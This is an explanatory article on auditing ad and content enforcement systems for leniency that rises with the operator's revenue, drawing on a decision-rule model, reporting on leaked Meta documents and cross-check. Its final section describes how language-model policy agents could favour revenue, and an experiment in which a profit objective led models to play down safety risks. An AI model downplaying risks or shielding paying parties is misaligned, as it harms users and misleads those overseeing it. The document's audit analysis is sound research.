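# Auditing AI enforcement systems for leniency that tracks the operator's revenue

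## What revenue-tracking leniency means

Revenue-tracking leniency is a pattern in which a company enforcing its rules acts less often against equally serious violations when acting would cost it more revenue. The term applies where a company judges the same parties that pay it. For example, a social network sells advertising space and decides which advertisements break its rules, and an app store takes a commission on sales and decides which apps to remove. Such a company is the operator. Its enforcement system includes everything from detecting a possible violation to imposing the final penalty, such as the software that scores each case, the cut-off for acting, the human reviewers, the penalties for repeat offenders and the appeals.

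There are too many cases for people to review each one closely. Google blocked or removed more than 8.3 billion ads in 2025, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. Operators therefore leave most of the work to classifiers, which are statistical models that sort cases into categories, and increasingly to large AI models. People still choose the targets, cut-offs and training examples, and the operator's commercial interest can influence any of those choices. An auditor who suspects this has happened must first know what pattern it would produce and what else could produce the same pattern.

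### One advertisement, from upload to appeal

Suppose someone uploads an ad for binary options, which are all-or-nothing bets on whether a price will rise or fall within a short period. Google and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, publish outlines of their ad review procedures, which are similar enough to show the ad's likely path.

Review begins before the ad runs. According to Meta's *Introduction to the Advertising Standards*, automated tools do most of the checking, usually within 24 hours. They may examine the ad's images, video, text and targeting, and the web page it links to. A classifier turns this material into a risk score, an estimate of the probability that the ad breaks a rule. Suppose the ad scores 0.60.

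The outcome depends on how the operator uses the score. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a process for posts in which one model makes the prediction and a separate system chooses whether to delete the post, reduce its visibility or send it to a human reviewer. That choice depends on an enforcement threshold, the risk score above which the operator acts. The operator blocks the binary options ad if the threshold is 0.50 but runs it if the threshold is 0.95, even though the ad and the classifier are the same in both cases.

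According to Google's *About enforcement procedures for repeat violations*, the company sends ads to trained reviewers when a decision needs context that an algorithm may lack, then trains its models on their decisions. Reviewers' habits, good or bad, can pass into the models this way.

Penalties for the advertiser build up slowly. Under Google's rules, a first violation of the binary options policy brings only a warning. The next brings a strike and a three-day hold, during which the account cannot run ads. Another violation within 90 days brings a second strike and a seven-day hold, and a third strike within a further 90 days brings suspension. The advertiser can appeal at each step, and a successful appeal against a strike removes the strike and releases the account at once. An ad that passes the first review can still fail later, because users can report it and the operator can check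 it again. Meta acknowledges that its review "may not detect all policy violations".

More capable AI is now entering this chain. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) describes a phased move to more advanced systems, with people still making decisions such as the final appeal against a disabled account. A policy agent is a language model that reads a case, applies the written rules and decides or recommends an action.

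### A miss rate that rises with revenue

The basic measure of leniency is the miss rate, the share of real violations against which the operator takes no action. Operators seldom publish anything that reveals it. Google reports that it stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion ads before anyone saw them, but that total includes only the ads it caught. If an operator catches 100 of 200 violating ads and stops 99 of those 100 before they run, it can also report 99%, even though its miss rate is 50%.

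A miss rate also needs a deadline, since an ad that comes down after ten days may already have reached most of its victims. Meta told the Oversight Board, which reviews its content decisions, that content gets most of its views soon after it is posted. The Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, issued in December 2022, treats any design choice that leaves violating content visible after a first review as under-enforcement.

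Revenue-tracking leniency is a miss rate that rises with the revenue at stake, for violations of the same type and severity. Without that last condition, the definition would include differences in enforcement that aren't favouritism. For example, if large advertisers mostly misuse trademarks and small ones mostly run scams, an operator that pursues scams harder will act less often against large advertisers without favouring them.

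General under-enforcement is a different fault from revenue-tracking leniency. One operator might miss 60% of scam ads from small and large advertisers alike, while another misses 5% from small advertisers and 20% from large ones. The first leaves far more fraud in place, but only the second shows leniency that tracks revenue. Meta announced a general loosening in January 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company's content filters would need much higher confidence before removing anything and accepted that they would catch less as a result. A higher threshold for everybody raises the miss rate, but it does not by itself make the miss rate depend on revenue.

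The pattern also does not prove intent. A classifier that learns from past decisions could copy reviewers' leniency towards familiar brands without anyone choosing that outcome. Stronger evidence of intent would be a record of why a decision was made. Horwitz and Tham (2025), reporting for Reuters, described an internal Meta document from May 2025 about rule-breaking ads from accounts controlled by large Chinese advertising partners. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the partners, and another answered that it would not, because "the revenue impact is too high". Meta's spokesperson replied that the figures in the document were not final and that enforcement had removed many dozens of accounts. The exchange gives a reason, which a table of miss rates cannot, but it concerns one decision about one group of partners and does not show how the automated system treats everyone else.

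### A decision rule, as an illustration

A few lines of algebra show how revenue could move a threshold. They are an illustration, and no operator is known to use this formula. Let

- p be the probability that the ad breaks a rule;
- H be the value that the operator puts on stopping one violation;
- C be the cost of wrongly punishing an innocent party, leaving aside the operator's own lost sales;
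- R be the revenue that the operator loses by acting.

If the operator acts, it gains H with probability p and incurs C with probability 1 − p. It loses R in both cases, since a fraudulent advertiser's money counts the same as an honest one's. Acting is worthwhile when

pH − (1 − p)C − R > 0.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(H + C) > C + R, so the operator acts when

p > (C + R) / (H + C).

When R is zero, this is the textbook rule for decisions whose errors have unequal costs. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, stated the general principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost. In an example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false alarm costs four times as much as a miss, so the threshold should be 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. A high threshold can therefore be proper. Revenue adds a term to the numerator but not to the denominator.

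In the table below, H is 100 and C is 20. The final column gives the error cost that would produce the same threshold for an operator with no revenue at stake.

| Revenue lost by acting (R) | Threshold when C = 20 | Error cost (C) giving the same threshold when R = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 20 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 94 | 0.95 | 1,900 |
| Above 100 | Above 1: the operator never acts | No value is high enough |

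The operator removes the binary options ad, which scored 0.60, if the advertiser is worth 0 or 40 to it, and leaves the ad up if the advertiser is worth 94. If the advertiser is worth more than 100, the operator leaves the ad up even when it is certain of a violation, because it would lose more revenue than it gains by stopping the violation. The 0.95 in the table happens to match the certainty that Meta required before banning a suspected fraudster, according to documents that Horwitz reported, but the match is not evidence of how Meta arrived at its figure.

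R is a net loss. When an operator blocks an ad, another bidder usually takes the space, so R is smaller than the blocked advertiser's spending. R is larger for suspending an account than for rejecting one ad, so the same operator could be strict about ads and lenient about accounts.

H is the value to the operator of stopping a violation, which may be well below the harm to the public. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that charges firms a price for each interaction with a user and can spend effort on finding and blocking harmful firms. In the version for social networks, a platform with no liability loses the price whenever it blocks a harmful firm and also pays for detection, so its most profitable level of effort is zero. Blocking becomes profitable only when the damages the platform expects to owe for a harmful interaction exceed the price it collects.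 In the terms of the rule above, liability raises H until it outweighs R. Marketplaces differ somewhat, because buyers who fear dangerous goods pay less, which gives the platform its own reason to remove harmful sellers. The model is theoretical and measures no actual platform, but it shows that an ordinary profit motive can produce leniency without any malice.

The rule also assumes that p is calibrated, so that about 60 of every 100 ads with a score of 0.60 are violations. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when a classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated. A classifier trained on few examples of large fraudsters may score them too low. The operator will then miss more of them even if it applies one threshold to everyone and ignores revenue,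 and an auditor could mistake this for leniency that tracks revenue.

### The rival explanation: mistakes that cost more

The main innocent explanation for leniency towards large accounts is that C rises with account size. Wrongly blocking a national retailer in the week of a sale hurts staff, suppliers and many shoppers, far more people than the owner and few customers hurt by wrongly blocking a small shop. A careful operator would therefore want to be surer before acting against the retailer, even if it had no interest in money.

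Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Meta told the Oversight Board that it made about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, and the Board calculated that even 99% accuracy would leave a million errors daily. Incorrect advertiser suspensions were also a problem at Google, which says it cut them by 80% in 2025.

Meta uses this argument to defend cross-check, a programme that gives some accounts extra review before the company acts on an apparent violation. In *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, Meta points out that wrongly removing a post from a page with a large following also harms the page's followers, and that an error involving a very large group can affect millions. The argument is a good one, but in the same document Meta also gives revenue as a reason for the extra review, explaining that it selects high-value advertisers for the programme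 "to protect revenue and build long-term trust in our platform".

Caution and self-interest can look identical from outside. An operator with C = 100 and no revenue at stake has a threshold of 0.50, and so does an operator with C = 20 and R = 40. Followers, customers and advertising spending tend to grow together, so an auditor can't distinguish the two motives just by comparing large and small accounts. Internal bookkeeping may not separate them either. Horwitz quoted a note in which a Meta manager counted revenue from scam ads and from "benign" ads blocked by mistake against a single allowance.

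Meta tracked how often cross-check's extra review overturned the first finding of a violation. For accounts on its special lists, the rate ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. A high rate could mean that the first findings were often wrong, which would justify the extra review, or that the later reviewers were too forgiving. Checking whether the final decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones would distinguish these explanations, but the Oversight Board found no sign that Meta did this.

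An audit must therefore separate C from R. Under the rule, C counts only to the extent that the party may be innocent, so its effect shrinks as p approaches 1, while the effect of R does not. Leniency towards near-certain violators is hard to explain by fear of error, and statistical comparisons across revenue levels can use this difference between C and R.

### Three claims an audit might support

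An audit might support the claim that a system under-enforces its rules, that its leniency correlates with the operator's revenue, or that revenue causes the leniency. Each claim needs stronger evidence than the one before.

Under-enforcement means that the operator misses many real violations. A single example cannot establish it. Horwitz bought ads promising a return of 10% a week and Meta ran them, which proves that such ads can get through but not how often they do. In *Security policy audits*, Narayanan and Lee (2022) draw on their own studies of companies that did not cooperate to argue that a company can dismiss a flaw as a one-off unless auditors measure its scale. They tested "SIM swaps", in which an attacker persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to the attacker's SIM card. Posing as attackers against their own accounts, they succeeded in 39 of 50 attempts, including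 all 30 at the three largest American carriers. An auditor of ad enforcement needs a similar rate, with a defensible count of real violations as its denominator.

Correlation with revenue means that, for violations of the same kind and severity, the miss rate is higher where more revenue is at stake. To show this, the auditor needs a reliable count and comparable cases at several revenue levels. The Oversight Board found that 42% of the content in cross-check's list-based review came from the United States and Canada, which had 9% of Facebook's monthly users and the highest revenue per person. These figures show a correlation between revenue and protection, but they do not establish one between revenue and missed violations because they do not control for the kind and severity of the violations.

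Revenue causes a decision if the operator would have decided differently had the revenue been different and everything else, including the harm a mistake would do, stayed the same. Even a perfect correlation between revenue and leniency doesn't prove this, because that harm may vary with revenue and be the actual cause. The auditor has to find or create a situation in which revenue changes and the harm does not, or obtain internal records that show how revenue entered the decision.

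## Where revenue enters enforcement decisions

Internal records showing how revenue entered a decision seldom become public. Meta's are the main exception. In November and December 2025, Reuters published articles based on internal Meta documents, and the Pulitzer Prizes have reprinted the articles under the title *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Employees in departments such as finance, legal, engineering and safety wrote the documents over about four years. The articles describe several points at which money could affect how Meta treats an advertiser.

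The people who passed the documents to Reuters chose what to hand over, and the reporters chose what to quote. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the documents give "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". In a longer statement, quoted in Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem*, the company objected that the leak covered its attempts to measure fraud but left out much of what it had done about the problem. A leaked document can establish that a rule or a conversation existed, but not how often staff followed the rule or whether someone changed it later.

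The best-known figure in the series is Meta's late-2024 projection that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. Even an exact figure would show only how much Meta earned from ads it should have stopped, not whether it was more lenient towards advertisers who paid more.

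### The certainty required for a ban

Horwitz reported that Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Suppose 100 advertisers each have a calibrated risk score of 0.90, so about 90 are fraudsters and 10 are honest. Under Meta's threshold, none of them are banned. A threshold of 0.90 would stop the 90 fraudsters but also ban the 10 honest advertisers. An operator might keep the higher threshold to protect the honest advertisers or to keep the fraudsters' money, and an auditor can't tell which from the threshold alone.

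Other documents suggest that Meta staff weighed fines against revenue. In a November 2024 document, they estimated that scam ads with "higher legal risk" brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost. Another document includes an estimate of up to $1 billion in expected penalties. In the decision rule set out earlier, H is the value to the operator of stopping a violation. H includes the expected fine, so these estimates imply that it is low. The November document also records that Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

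If revenue did influence the 95% figure, it made Meta more lenient towards all suspected fraudsters, large or small, so comparing accounts by size would not detect its influence. A comparison between countries might detect it, because Meta's executives agreed in October 2024 to concentrate on places where they feared regulators would act soon. The same scam should then last longer in countries with weaker regulators.

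Outsiders cannot see risk scores, but they can see when an account stays live despite many complaints. In 2025 a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts from one report and found two still live more than six months later, one of them advertising unlicensed casinos. Meta removed both once Reuters pointed them out. Five accounts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the quick removals suggest the violations were not hard to recognise.

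An outside count can also differ from Meta's because the two apply different rules. Singapore police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% broke its written policies. The others, which included promotions for fake concert tickets, broke "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". An auditor who treats all 146 as violations will calculate a much higher miss rate than Meta would.

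### Charging suspects more

Advertisers on Meta compete for space in an auction. Before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate the odds that each advertiser is a fraudster. Under a policy introduced in 2024, an advertiser that looks suspicious but falls below the ban threshold must pay higher prices to win, which Meta calls "penalty bids". Stone said the aim was to reduce scam ads by making suspicious advertisers less competitive.

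An operator can ban an advertiser, leave it alone, or charge it a penalty. The invented figures below show what each option might earn from 1,000 ad slots. A suspected fraudster normally pays $10 a slot, the penalty raises its price to $14, and other advertisers will pay $9 for any slot the suspect gives up.

| Operator's choice | Slots the suspect buys | Suspect pays | Others pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
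| No action | 1,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Penalty that deters a little | 600 | $8,400 | $3,600 | $12,000 |
| Penalty that deters a lot | 100 | $1,400 | $8,100 | $9,500 |
| Ban | 0 | $0 | $9,000 | $9,000 |

Stone said that tests in the months after the change showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total ad revenue. The fall in revenue counts against the suspicion that Meta raised prices to make money. But it also fits the third row, where the penalty earns less than doing nothing but more than a ban. To learn whether revenue affected the choice between a penalty and a ban, an auditor would need Meta's estimate of what the bans would have cost.

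Meta found in 2024 that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 biggest advertisers worldwide, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It charged the company more as a penalty rather than banning it. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties, but did not say when.

Ordinary users cannot tell a penalised ad from one that Meta never suspected, since both keep running. But advertisers can see their own costs, so testers could buy the same audience for a suspicious-looking ad and an ordinary one and compare the prices. Users' responses to the ads might also affect the prices, however.

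### A limit on lost revenue

A revenue guardrail is an internal limit on how much revenue a company may lose to enforcement in a given period. According to a February 2025 document, the Meta team vetting questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its total revenue in the first half of that year. That was about $135 million out of $90 billion. Meta earned about 26 times that limit every six months from the scam ads with higher legal risk, though other teams also worked against scams.

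Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. The manager in charge had told staff, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Both statements could be true if the team could exceed the figure with permission from superiors. Records of such requests and the responses to them would show how firm the limit was.

A firm limit can produce revenue-tracking leniency even in a team that doesn't care about money. Suppose the team wants only to prevent harm and avoid mistakes, but each ban uses up some of its allowance. Let λ be the value of the harm it could prevent elsewhere with one more dollar of allowance. The team should then ban an advertiser when

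p > (C + λR) / (H + C).

While the allowance is plentiful, λ is zero and revenue has no effect. With the earlier values of H = 100 and C = 20, an advertiser worth R = 40 has a threshold of 0.17 when λ is 0, 0.50 when λ is 1 and 0.83 when λ is 2. An advertiser worth nothing has a threshold of 0.17 at every value of λ. The gap closes if H and C both grow in proportion to an advertiser's spending, because the limit then raises everyone's threshold equally.

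Such a limit could show up in the timing of bans. A team that used up its allowance too fast would ban fewer large advertisers towards the end of each half-year and more once the next allowance began. An outsider with records of when large advertisers' ads disappeared could look for that cycle, but it would not appear if managers spread the allowance evenly.

The cost of enforcement also figured in Meta's decisions about which advertisers to admit. Meta's staff estimated that universal verification, which would require every advertiser to pass an identity check before buying ads, would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce total revenue by up to 4.8%. The company decided to adopt it only where the law required it, as in Taiwan. Stone said that verification was "not a silver bullet" and that advertisers Meta considers verified now supply 70% of its revenue. Where platforms display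 advertisers' verified identities, outsiders can at least count the ads that lack one.

### Strikes for large accounts

According to a 2024 document, Meta did not block a small advertiser until it had received at least eight flags for promoting financial fraud. Meta let some of its larger customers, which it called "High Value Accounts", keep advertising after more than 500 strikes, according to other documents. These figures are the closest thing in the series to a written rule that favours advertisers for their spending. Reuters did not print a response from Meta to these figures.

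The ratio of more than 60 to 1 probably overstates the difference in treatment. The figures come from different documents, and a flag may not be the same as a strike. Large advertisers also run more ads. Eight flags on 200 ads is the same rate, 4%, as 500 strikes on 12,500 ads.

Whether caution could justify the higher limit depends on who confirmed the strikes. If a classifier issued them automatically and wrongly flagged 4% of honest ads, an honest company with 12,500 ads would collect about 500 strikes. If human reviewers had upheld most of those strikes, the chance that the company was innocent would be tiny. Fear of a mistaken ban would then explain very little of the extra tolerance, which would look much more like protection of revenue.

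An outsider could count how many of an advertiser's ads Meta removes before the account disappears, and compare that with how many ads the account ran. This requires a record that keeps removed ads and links each one to the account that bought it.

### Protection through an agency

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of roughly 10%. It also gives them a protection known internally as "mistake prevention" or "whitelisting". When automated systems flag an ad from one of these agencies, the ad stays live until a person has reviewed it, which may take days or never happen. According to one document, the delay gave scammers enough time to gain "massive impressions". When an advertiser doesn't use such an agency, Meta often removes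 a flagged ad immediately, as Horwitz confirmed with an early test ad.

The protection applies to whoever uses the account. The big agencies share their accounts with smaller ones, which rent them out, so a fraudster with a few hundred dollars can get the same delay in enforcement as a major client. Leniency then depends on how much revenue the agency brings the operator. An auditor who ranked advertisers by their own spending could miss this leniency.

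In May 2025, Meta's staff sampled Chinese ads during a spike in violations. They found 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of violating ads in the previous month. More than 75% of that spending came from accounts under partner protection. Most Chinese advertising reaches Meta through the protected agencies, so they might account for that share even if they break the rules no more often than other sellers.

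The response is better evidence. As described earlier, a colleague ruled out punishing the partners because of the revenue impact. The enforcement team proposed closing only a small group of accounts that human reviewers had found to be running banned ads almost exclusively. Those accounts brought in $2.8 million a month from harmful ads, a tenth of the total. The staff wanted to check that colleagues responsible for ad growth wouldn't object before closing even these. Fear of wrongly punishing honest advertisers can hardly explain that check, because people had already reviewed the accounts.

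Stone called the document's figures provisional and said that over 18 months Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads submitted through its Chinese partners, usually before users saw them. Stone also said Meta cuts the commissions of partners who submit too many violating ads. Lazarus (2025) reports in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* that Meta proactively detected more than 99% of the reseller accounts it found breaking its fraud policies. Like Google's 99%, that figure excludes whatever the company never found. Rob Leathern, who once ran Meta's business integrity operations, told Lazarus that a platform could measure each partner's violation rate and drop those with the highest rates.

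Some sellers advertise the protection openly. Yinolink, an official Meta partner, promised customers an "80% lower chance of suspension than other regular agents". This claim is poor evidence of the true rate, but the market for such protection suggests that buyers think it works. A more direct measure would be how long flagged ads stay up, if an outsider could compare ads bought through agencies with similar ads bought directly.

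### Staffing and the China crackdown

Revenue can also affect enforcement through the priorities a company sets for its staff. In 2022 Meta classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters posing as celebrities or major brands, whose victims included advertisers and public figures Meta didn't want to upset. Meta's commercial interest favoured stricter enforcement against this kind of scam. An auditor would see this as faster removal of fake celebrity and brand ads than of equally harmful scams that impersonated no one.

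Meta's advertising revenue from China rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024. Meta calculated that about 19% of the 2024 revenue came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. A new anti-fraud team cut that share to 9% in the second half of 2024. Late that year, Meta asked the team to pause its work, citing an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (Zuckerberg), and then disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%.

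Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its disbanding. He said Zuckerberg told teams to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere, including in China. In a post quoted by Lazarus, Stone also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months. That decline does not contradict the documents, because reports could fall worldwide while the Chinese share rose.

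The fall to 9% suggests that much of the earlier under-enforcement came from a lack of effort. The reason the effort stopped is less clear, because Reuters could not learn what the strategy pivot involved and other things changed at about the same time. For example, Meta had lifted a freeze on approving new Chinese agencies, and half of the $240 million a year in advertising from those agencies broke its rules. The decision to lift the freeze does have a recorded motive, which was to "unlock" revenue. Stone said that Meta reimposed the freeze in late 2024 because of high rates of misconduct.

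In February 2025 managers also dropped the goal of bringing Chinese ads into line with those from the rest of the world, and chose to "maintain the % of global harm" from China. Stone said this was part of focusing resources on the most serious harms worldwide. That defence is reasonable if the staff who stopped working on Chinese fraud moved to more serious harms, which staffing records could confirm.

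Someone tracking violating ads by the advertiser's home country might have noticed the fall and the rebound without a leak. They would have had to account for changes in how many scams people attempt, because a drop in attempts can look like good enforcement even if the operator has changed nothing. For example, Meta's staff observed that scam rates drop worldwide during China's Golden Week holiday in October, when hundreds of millions of people travel.

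### Extra reviews under cross-check

Most of the evidence on cross-check comes from Meta's answers to the Oversight Board, so it does not depend on a leak. Meta explains in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it built the programme to prevent over-enforcement. Posts from accounts on Meta's special lists stay up during the extra reviews.

Meta told the Board that advertising spending was one factor in deciding who went on the lists, along with how senior an executive would have to deal with the fallout from a mistake. In its published reply to the Board's recommendations, Meta added that its Legal and Partnerships teams decide who qualifies for three of the six categories of list. It agreed to separate accounts listed for business reasons from those listed to protect free expression, but only "wherever possible".

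The order of the reviews also favours leaving posts up. A post from a listed account can go through as many as four further reviews after the first finding, and it stays up if any reviewer finds no violation. If each reviewer independently makes the wrong call 10% of the time, a real violation has a 19% chance of staying up with two further reviews (1 − 0.9²) and a 34% chance with four (1 − 0.9⁴). The same design also protects innocent posts. With two further reviews, only 1% of those wrongly flagged by the first check would come down. Reviewers' mistakes probably overlap in practice, which would make both effects smaller.

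Delay adds to the leniency. Decisions took more than five days on average and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. The Wall Street Journal and the Guardian reported that the footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that the video had 56 million views before Meta removed it more than a day later. Meta blamed a backlog. It told the Board that it generally considered preventing wrongful removals more important than limiting views of violating content, "due to the perception of censorship". This business reason concerns reputation more than the revenue from any one account.

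The Board asked whether listed accounts also received lighter penalties. Meta replied that it had no statistically significant data. In its later response, Meta said that listed accounts face a strike limit like everyone else and that it disables accounts that reach the limit. But it would not remove an account from the lists for its number of violations alone, partly because a mistaken penalty could be severe for "Meta's business interests".

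Meta refused to publicly mark the accounts on its cross-check list, arguing that this would make them targets for false reports and encourage abuse of the system. It also declined to publish how many views violating posts collect while awaiting review. Outsiders can only infer which accounts are protected by looking at how long obvious violations stay up, and a long delay may just mean that nobody reported the post. Some of this may be out of date, because the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* credits Meta with having since "addressed bias in its cross-check system".

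### Reports from YouTube and OnlyFans

Staff accounts and documents from two other companies suggest similar leniency. In August 2019 the Washington Post interviewed eleven current and former moderators at YouTube, which earns advertising revenue from its creators' videos. According to NDTV's reprint of the article, the moderators accused YouTube of punishing its most lucrative creators more lightly and interpreting its rules on bullying and demeaning speech more loosely for them. Futurism reported YouTube's response that it applies its policies "consistently, regardless of who a creator is".

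OnlyFans, a British site best known for pornography, takes 20% of what subscribers pay its creators, as Citi Newsroom noted in its coverage of a 2021 BBC investigation. According to the BBC report, republished by MyJoyOnline, the BBC had obtained internal documents, described as a "compliance manual", in which staff were asked to be more lenient towards successful accounts. Moderators could also give an account several warnings for posting illegal content before deciding to close it, a point the BBC repeated a year later in *Young children exploited on OnlyFans, says US agent*. OnlyFans did remove the illegal content. It denied that the documents were manuals or "official guidance" and said that it does not tolerate breaches of its terms.

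Neither case provides a miss rate. The eleven moderators who agreed to speak to a newspaper may not be typical, and they could have mistaken careful handling of borderline videos for favouritism. The OnlyFans instruction is more direct evidence because it gives success as a reason for leniency, but closing a successful creator's account by mistake also does more harm. Outsiders can see when a popular creator's account stays up after a public violation on either site, but they usually can't see the warnings given to smaller creators, which they would need for a comparison.

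## How a language-model policy agent can become lenient

According to the BBC, OnlyFans asked moderators in internal documents to be more lenient towards successful accounts. An operator could give a policy agent the same instruction in one sentence, but the agent could also become lenient without it. In experiments published in 2026, a general instruction to maximise profit led some language models to play down safety risks. None of the experiments involved an actual enforcement system, so they show only that the problem is possible.

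### Language models in enforcement today

Most of the public information concerns Meta. Social Media Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that AI tools handled half of Meta's content review tasks by June 2026 and that the company aimed for 90% by the end of the year. The plan covers ads as well as posts, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026). Meta trains the models on human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, and recently told staff to replace Google's Gemini with its own model, Muse Spark.

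Meta says its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. Meta (2026) also reported that an AI system that spots fake shop websites cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7%. An insider quoted by The Decoder complained that the models still remove harmless content and that the rollout has too little oversight.

These figures are averages, which can improve even as enforcement against large advertisers weakens. Suppose human reviewers miss 20% of violations by all advertisers, while a model misses 16% of those by small advertisers and 30% of those by large ones. If small advertisers commit 90% of violations, switching to the model lowers the overall miss rate to 17.4%.

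Google's ad business also has a language-model review system, which *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites as an example of industry adoption. Researchers at Meta and at the Chinese companies Tencent and Kuaishou have described how they train models to judge or correct ads. They publish only prompt templates and excerpts, so outsiders still don't know what input a live policy agent receives.

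### Four routes for revenue

A policy agent can most simply become lenient through a business objective in its instructions. An operator might tell the agent to apply the rules while supporting growth or keeping good relations with advertisers, and leave it to work out what that means for a doubtful ad. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) describes an "agentic loyalty problem", in which an agent serves the company that deploys it instead of its user. In the paper's example, a shopping agent finds an item at $425 but chooses a $450 offer because its company has a deal with the seller. A policy agent already works for the operator, so one that protected revenue might be following its instructions, even though the scam ads it allowed would harm users.

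The case file can also reveal the account's value to the agent. Liu and colleagues, who work at Meta, published an example prompt with spaces for the account's name, biography, country, follower count and recent posts, but not its spending. A follower count can help expose an impersonator, but accounts with many followers also tend to be worth more to a platform. If an operator added monthly ad spending, or a label such as Meta's "High Value Account", the agent might treat it as a sign of honesty or a reason to be careful, even without instructions about money.

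Training is harder to see from outside. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a formula scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the formula uses the gains and losses in the decision rule set out earlier, including the lost revenue, the agent gets its best average score by following that rule's threshold, even though nobody has written the threshold down. To do this, the agent needs some clue, such as a brand name, from which to estimate the revenue at stake.

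The scoring formulas published so far contain no revenue term. Liu and colleagues give equal weight to the correct decision, the required format, the length of the reasoning and its quality. In *BLM-Guard*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reward a Kuaishou model for the correct label, the format and reasoning that fits the rules. However, their examples of compliant ads include popular videos with few complaints. If those come mostly from large advertisers, the model could learn to associate the look of large advertisers' ads with honesty.

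Even a mild concession to advertisers can reduce compliance. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *R^3*, trained a Tencent model to rewrite the wording of rejected video ads. When the training rewarded compliance, 89.94% of the rewritten ads passed Tencent's violation detector. Adding a reward for changing fewer sentences, which advertisers prefer, cut the pass rate to 83.43%. The full method, which trained for compliance alone before adding other goals, reached 85.50%. This model corrects ads and doesn't decide penalties, but training a policy agent with a revenue term could cause a similar trade-off.

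A performance measure can also hide an increase in leniency. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system built at Meta to detect misleading ads and evaluates it mainly on how well it recognises legitimate ones, since a false alarm blocks an honest advertiser. A model with no special training cleared only 52% of legitimate ads and missed 3.3% of misleading ones. The best version of the system cleared 81% and missed 6.7%. That may well be a good trade, and nothing suggests that it favoured large advertisers. But the standard summary score for detecting misleading ads rose even though the miss rate roughly doubled, so an auditor who looked only at that score would see an improvement.

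Finally, revenue can affect which cases reach a person. WYSU (2025) reported that Meta said it used language models to screen out some posts when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rules, so that reviewers could focus on posts more likely to break them. If an agent clears large advertisers too readily at this stage, no reviewer will catch the mistake. An operator could also require a person's approval before the agent removes a large advertiser's ad, much as Meta did for its Chinese agencies. Large advertisers' ads would then stay up longer while awaiting approval, even if the agent judged all advertisers identically.

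### An experiment with a profit objective

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested the effect of including a business objective in a model's instructions. Eric So, of MIT's business school, gave eight language models from eight companies the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. In each trial, a model read one document and reported what it found, how serious it was and whether it needed the board's attention.

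Each of the three documents contained an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from one of the company's own experts:

- Workplace safety incidents rose from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that they were still below a reporting threshold.
- One shift worked 20% of the hours but had 7 of the 12 near misses, which the plant's safety manager put down to a good reporting culture.
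- A bathroom cleaner's eye-irritation score fell on the boundary of a hazard category, and the regulatory manager argued for the milder classification.

So's experiment varied one paragraph of the instructions. A third of the trials left it out. Another third told the model that its primary objective was to "maximize Meridian's profitability" (Meridian was the company), but warned it against both escalating routine matters and missing serious risks. The remaining third added a description of the consequences of each mistake. Every combination was repeated 50 times, for a total of 3 × 3 × 8 × 50 = 3,600 trials. A panel of three language models classified each answer by majority vote.

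With the profit objective, the share of answers that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points, or by 5.4 points in the version that described the costs of both mistakes. Recommendations to escalate to the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%, and to 66.0% in the version with costs. The models also rated the same facts as less severe. Without the objective, they almost never rated a risk as low (0.3%), but low ratings appeared in both profit versions.

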